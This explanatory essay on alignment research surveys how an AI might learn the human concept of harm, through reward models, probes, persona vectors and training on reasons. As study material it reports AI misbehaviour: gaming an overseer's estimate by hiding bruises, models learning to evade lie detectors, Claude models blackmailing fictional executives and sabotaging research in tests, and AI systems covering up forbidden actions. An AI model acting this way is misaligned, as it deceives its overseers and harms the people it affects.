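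| Plan | Actual chance of good treatment | Maya's estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Hire more staff | 90% | 84% |
| Hide the bruises | 80% | 89% |

An AI that maximises Maya's estimate hides the bruises. In Wentworth's own example, an AI that learns from such rankings may conclude that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

The obvious remedy is to have the AI maximise the real $u(Z)$, but $Z$ belongs to Maya's model. The AI has its own variables $W$, such as staff rotas, drug doses and pulse rates. It needs a translation $f$ from its variables to hers, so that it can maximise

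$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[u(f(W))\mid a]$$

Suppose the AI considers sedating the residents, who would then be calm and unhurt and never complain. One translation counts people as well treated if they are calm and unhurt. Another also requires that they can do what they like. The two agree about every nursing home Maya has known, because none of them sedated anyone, so we can't tell from her past judgments which translation is right.

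Asking Maya to rank actions instead of pictures would help only if she could work out all the consequences of each action, her model of the world were accurate, and the actions made sense in that model. Someone who lived before modern science could hardly rank plans for genetic engineering. Watching what she does also has limits, because she may care about people her choices will never affect.

Some latent variables have no counterpart in the world. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, no arrangement of matter determines whether the ghosts are happy. Harm poses a milder version of this problem because, on the counterfactual account, it depends partly on what would have happened otherwise, which even a complete physical description of the actual world doesn't include. The translation therefore has to include a causal model, and on some accounts a default as well.

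### Trees, injuries and tips

The hopeful reply is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that very different learners facing the same world will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. In Wentworth's example, even an alien with a radically different model of the world could notice that trees form a pattern, because examining one tree gives information about others. If harm is like this, a capable AI will learn something close to the human concept without anyone having to define it, and a translation between the two will exist.

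There is some evidence that different learning systems converge on similar concepts. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) cites several papers that found surprising similarities between representations in brains and in artificial networks. Language models from three developers also arranged emotions along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant that matched people's ratings. But those models had all learned from human writing, so their agreement may come from the text rather than from the world itself.

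Harm is probably a mixed case. Injury and death are patterns that an alien biologist could recognise, but it could judge whether a missing tip harms a waiter only by studying local customs. The translation would then depend on facts about people's attitudes, which are harder to observe than a broken arm.

An Alignment Forum post on the pointer resolution problem objects that even if a weak form of the hypothesis is true, an AI's concepts of what people care about could be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept may be good enough for predicting text, since predicting a sentence rarely requires knowing whether sedation is harmful. It is more dangerous in a planner, which looks for extreme ways to score well and may find them in cases where the concept is vague.

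### Changing what a planner aims for

Designers ordinarily reward an AI for the behaviour they want, but the AI may still learn some other goal that happened to produce that behaviour in training. Wentworth's proposal to directly make a suitable concept the target of the AI's search for plans would remove this risk, known as the inner alignment problem. It would not help designers choose the target. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth calls the approach too fragile to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

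The main objection is that there may be no separate search to retarget. One commenter expected trained systems to rely mostly on heuristics, because searching through huge numbers of plans is inefficient. If an AI generates ten plans and picks the best, most of the work is in generating them, and changing how it picks won't change how it generates them. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches through moves but gets much of its strength from knowledge about winning, including stored solutions to endgames. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, that knowledge would be nearly useless.

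Wentworth replied that a general planner can generate new heuristics for new goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. People also take on arbitrary goals all the time, and Wentworth gave the example of an office organiser whose jobs had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The critic conceded that an AI could be built this way but still expected search to play a minor part.

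This is partly an empirical question, and work on harm in chat models hasn't answered it. That work studies a harmfulness direction that influences whether a model refuses a request, and a model can refuse without searching over plans.

### Learning to love the moon

Byrnes has a related plan for an AI, not yet built, that would learn in roughly the way he thinks the brain does. It would learn a model of the world, and a separate component would assign a value to each thought. According to his two-subsystem account, signals from inborn circuits train such values in people, but an engineer would edit them in the AI.

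Byrnes illustrates this with a person whose greatest hero announces that the moon is wonderful. The listener might start gazing at the moon, collecting moon-themed cards and opposing any villain who wanted to blow it up, all because one concept has acquired a positive value. In a simple version, the value of a thought is a sum over the concepts in it:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i a_i V_i$$

Here $a_i$ is how strongly the thought activates concept $i$, and $V_i$ is the value attached to that concept. Engineers would wait until the AI had learned the concept of human flourishing, find the activity that represents it, and give the concept a very high value. The AI should then favor plans that activate the concept. Engineers could find that activity by recording what becomes active in the AI when a person in a video says "human flourishing".

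Harm is a more awkward target in this scheme. Both "hurt Tom" and "stop someone from hurting Tom" activate the concept, so the formula would make both thoughts unpleasant. Byrnes suggests that when a thought has two steps, such as the moon being there and then gone, its value comes from the change between them. Applied to harm, this would make it attractive to think of danger appearing and then passing. Unless the AI also counted the appearance of the danger as a loss, it could gain by putting Tom in danger and then rescuing him.

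Byrnes thinks targets that concern the AI's own conduct, such as "I am being helpful", would be harder to locate than flourishing or harm. To find the activity for "I am being helpful", engineers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, which looks the same from the outside as pretending. They can look for the activity for flourishing or harm while the AI watches people.

The recording from the video might represent someone saying the words, and engineers would need further tests to rule this out. Byrnes is more worried about what happens later, as the AI learns and thinks of new options. A concept such as flourishing is a bundle of associations that have gone together so far, but in new situations some may no longer go with the others. A sedated person, for example, is calm but not free. The AI would then settle on what it cares about, and the designers would have no control over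 the outcome. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, Byrnes again lists this clash with continuous learning among his top concerns about the plan, and is also unnerved that no agent has ever had such a motivation system.

Byrnes's alternative is to put something like human social instincts into the AI's reward function. At least a few people with those instincts turn out wise and kind, which suggests the plan could work. But the instincts may have good effects only in agents that run at human speed and live in a society where nobody is too powerful. Byrnes thinks both plans have severe problems and says he has no better ideas.

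### Reward models

Developers of chat models already use a learned model of what people value. Graders compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Developers then train the chat model to write replies that score well.

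The reward model is usually a language model that ends in a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is its last activation. It therefore works like a linear probe, except that training also changes the network that produces $h$. It can make the same mistakes as a probe. For example, if graders reject replies about weapons more often than replies about subtle scams, a direction that mixes harm with weapons will predict their choices quite well.

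Graders, like Maya, also judge only what they can see, so the reward model learns their estimates. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) adds that a large reward model can fit the same limited set of comparisons in many ways, which then give different scores to new replies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran into an error of this sort at Anthropic when they tried using the company's own reward model to select examples of an AI behaving well in ethical dilemmas. This worked even worse than keeping the examples in which the AI had avoided the misconduct. They believe the reward model had a poor representation of good behaviour in those situations.

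Researchers know less about how a network organises such judgments internally. Several methods predict rewards from a language model's activations, but according to *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work had not identified how the activations organise that information. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high score for a harmless reply whether the network represents harm or only a collection of cues. They could check using the tests applied to other probes, starting with the museum brochure and the swindler's letter.

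### One plan in two thousand

A small error rate is tolerable in a harm detector used only for monitoring, but it matters much more when an AI uses the detector to choose its actions. Suppose an AI generates $n$ plans, of which one in 100 is harmful, and the harmful ones happen to be the most effective. The detector flags 95% of harmful plans. The AI discards every flagged plan and carries out the most effective one left.

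One plan in 2,000 is both harmful and missed by the detector ($0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$). The AI will carry out such a plan if it thinks of at least one, which happens with probability $1-(1-0.0005)^n$ when it considers $n$ plans. The last column is for a detector that misses only one harmful plan in 1,000.

| Plans considered | Harmful choice, detector misses 5% | Harmful choice, detector misses 0.1% |
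|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 10% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. The AI's choices get worse because a longer search is more likely to find a harmful plan that the detector misses, and the AI prefers such a plan to any harmless one. A better detector delays the problem, but a still longer search brings it back. The danger is greatest when harmful plans work better than harmless ones. If they worked no better, the AI would pick an undetected harmful plan only about once in 2,000 decisions, however long it searched.

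Training can do the same without any explicit search, since it strengthens whatever earned reward, including behaviour that fooled the detector. If the detector reads the activations of the model being trained, the model can also learn to represent harm in a way the detector misses. In experiments that trained models against lie detectors, the models could learn either to be honest or to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector missed few lies and the training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

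### Paying a model for what a probe reads

Despite these risks, Prasad and colleagues used probes as rewards to train Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to invent fewer facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, checked claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is made up. When a claim looks doubtful, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it, and further probes grade the result. The reward is that grade multiplied by scores for being readable and on topic.

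The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't earn reward by changing its own activations, though it could still write text that misled the probes. The probes were also simple, which left them fewer ways to fit the labels by accident, and the probabilities they gave roughly matched how often they were right.

The full system made up 58% fewer facts than the original Gemma. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model inventing less in the first place, while 13 came from the corrections themselves and 35 from inserting them into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained model did about 31% better with the same monitor and insertions, so roughly half of the benefit did not require using the probes as rewards. Grading a correction with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as having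 Gemini check it.

This is encouraging for a reward based on harm, but harm is harder to label than factual accuracy. Gemini could look up whether a claim was true, so its labels were fairly reliable. Labels for harm would depend on someone's judgment, because nobody can look up how the widower would have fared without the letter. The probe would learn the errors in that judgment along with the concept.

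### Adding the bad trait during training

A concept direction can also shape training without serving as a reward. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes difference-in-means directions for character traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. The researchers fine-tune a model on flawed data that would normally teach it one of these traits, while adding that trait's direction to its activations.

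The method pushes a model towards malice during training to prevent it from becoming malicious, and Anthropic compares it to a vaccine. Suppose training on the flawed data would shift the model 2 units along the malice direction. If the researchers add those 2 units themselves, training no longer pushes the weights in that direction. When training ends, the researchers stop adding the vector, and the model is about as malicious as it was before. In Anthropic's experiments on small open models, this limited the unwanted traits with little loss of general ability. Subtracting the vector after ordinary training also suppressed the traits but reduced general ability more.

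Using a direction this way doesn't train the model to fool a detector, because no reward depends on the reading. The direction must still be specific to the trait. Supplying the toy network's mixed arrow would keep the model from becoming more harmful, but also from learning some of the information about weapons in the data.

### Training on brain scans

If human brains represent harm, developers might try to copy that representation into a model. Karpov and colleagues tried this with four language models, using the scans from Koster-Hale's experiments. The models were small and old even in 2024, with 108 million to 864 million weights. The researchers trained them to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions, to judge everyday moral situations from the ETHICS benchmark, or both.

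The researchers measured a model's similarity to the brain by fitting a regression that predicts brain activity from the model's activations, then correlating its predictions with scans not used to fit it. Before any tuning, this brain score was 0.217 for BERT-large and 0.271 for DeBERTa. Training on the scans and the moral judgments together changed the scores to 0.213 and 0.273, and no method of tuning raised them significantly. Adding the scans also didn't make the models better at ETHICS than training on ETHICS alone. The models predicted activity in regions involved in moral judgment and theory of mind no better than in the visual regions included as a control.

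Karpov and colleagues conclude that the field needs more data. The scans contain little to learn from, since even accidental and intentional harm produced very similar patterns, and larger datasets and newer models might do better. But a model that matched the scans well could still have learned the wrong concept, because the brain signal that best predicts people's moral ratings may track wrongness in general rather than harm. Asking people what they consider harmful is cheaper than scanning them and gives a model clearer answers to learn from.

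### Examples and reasons

Developers can also try to strengthen a model's use of its moral concepts through ordinary training on text. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of doing this at Anthropic, after Claude 4 models blackmailed fictional executives in tests. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

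| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

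Training on ten thousand examples of good conduct improved test results surprisingly little, although the examples closely resembled the tests. Training on examples in which the AI explained its conduct worked far better. To produce these, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed the instructions before training.

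The advice is the most informative case because it differs so much from the tests. The user, rather than the AI, is tempted to break a rule, and the AI only gives advice. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the tests. The last row shows that the advice barely helped without the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes the values the company wants its models to have. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the replies said rather than from the topic or the format. The rewrite may also have improved the replies in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the benefit to the reasons alone.

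Training on dilemmas like the tests also made the tests less useful. A test is a kind of detector, and training selects for any model that passes it, whether or not it behaves well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the training.

Training a model on documents can change its behavior without showing it any conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave models documents about different sets of values, then gave them identical training on conduct. The models could learn different values depending on the documents. So examples of good conduct leave open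 which values the conduct serves, and the documents help determine which ones the model learns.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with the earlier results, which show that some training generalises better than other training. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. They also found that a model could answer differently when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, a sign that it hadn't fully taken on the character it had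 read about.

There is also evidence on the other side. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers. But public benchmarks already measure these failures, and Lindsey is mostly concerned about behaviour that appears where nobody was measuring.

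Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Perhaps training on reasons connects the model's conduct to concepts it already has, including harm, while training on examples alone teaches it to recognise a type of scene. Researchers could test this by using activation steering to weaken the harmfulness direction while each model faces a new dilemma. If the explanation is right, the model trained on reasons should start to misbehave again, and the one trained on examples alone should change less.

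### Whose concept of harm?

In each of these methods, the concept of harm comes from particular people. A model's first concept comes from the people whose writing it was trained on, a reward model's comes from the graders, and a constitution's comes from the company that wrote it. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude. If documents determine how a model interprets its examples, as Li and colleagues found, the people who write those documents have considerable power over what the model will count as harm.

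People disagree about morality along political and cultural lines. In surveys by Haidt, Graham and others, American liberals based their moral judgments mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Dyadic theorists would add that the two groups may perceive different victims in the same act. The moral directions that Yu and colleagues found in language models don't avoid this problem, since pushing a model along them also shifted its answers about politics.

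Averaging the graders' answers hides their disagreement and favours the majority. Suppose 70% of graders firmly prefer a reply that treats flag-burning as harmless, and 30% just as firmly prefer one that calls it harmful. To predict that the first reply wins 70% of the time, the reward model scores it $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher than the second. It would give the same scores if every grader were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards "harmless". The scores therefore represent a sharp disagreement as a mild preference that none of the graders holds, and a chat model trained to maximise the score will still give the reply the majority prefers.

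A designer could instead have the AI avoid what its user would consider harmful. The AI could then treat a missing tip as a harm in Chicago but not in Rome. This approach would also fit Wentworth's guess that a user's intention is easier to express than human values. But the user is not always the person who gets hurt. The swindler may sincerely believe that a lonely widower has no real use for his savings, and an AI that adopted the swindler's concept of harm would help write the letter that defrauds him.
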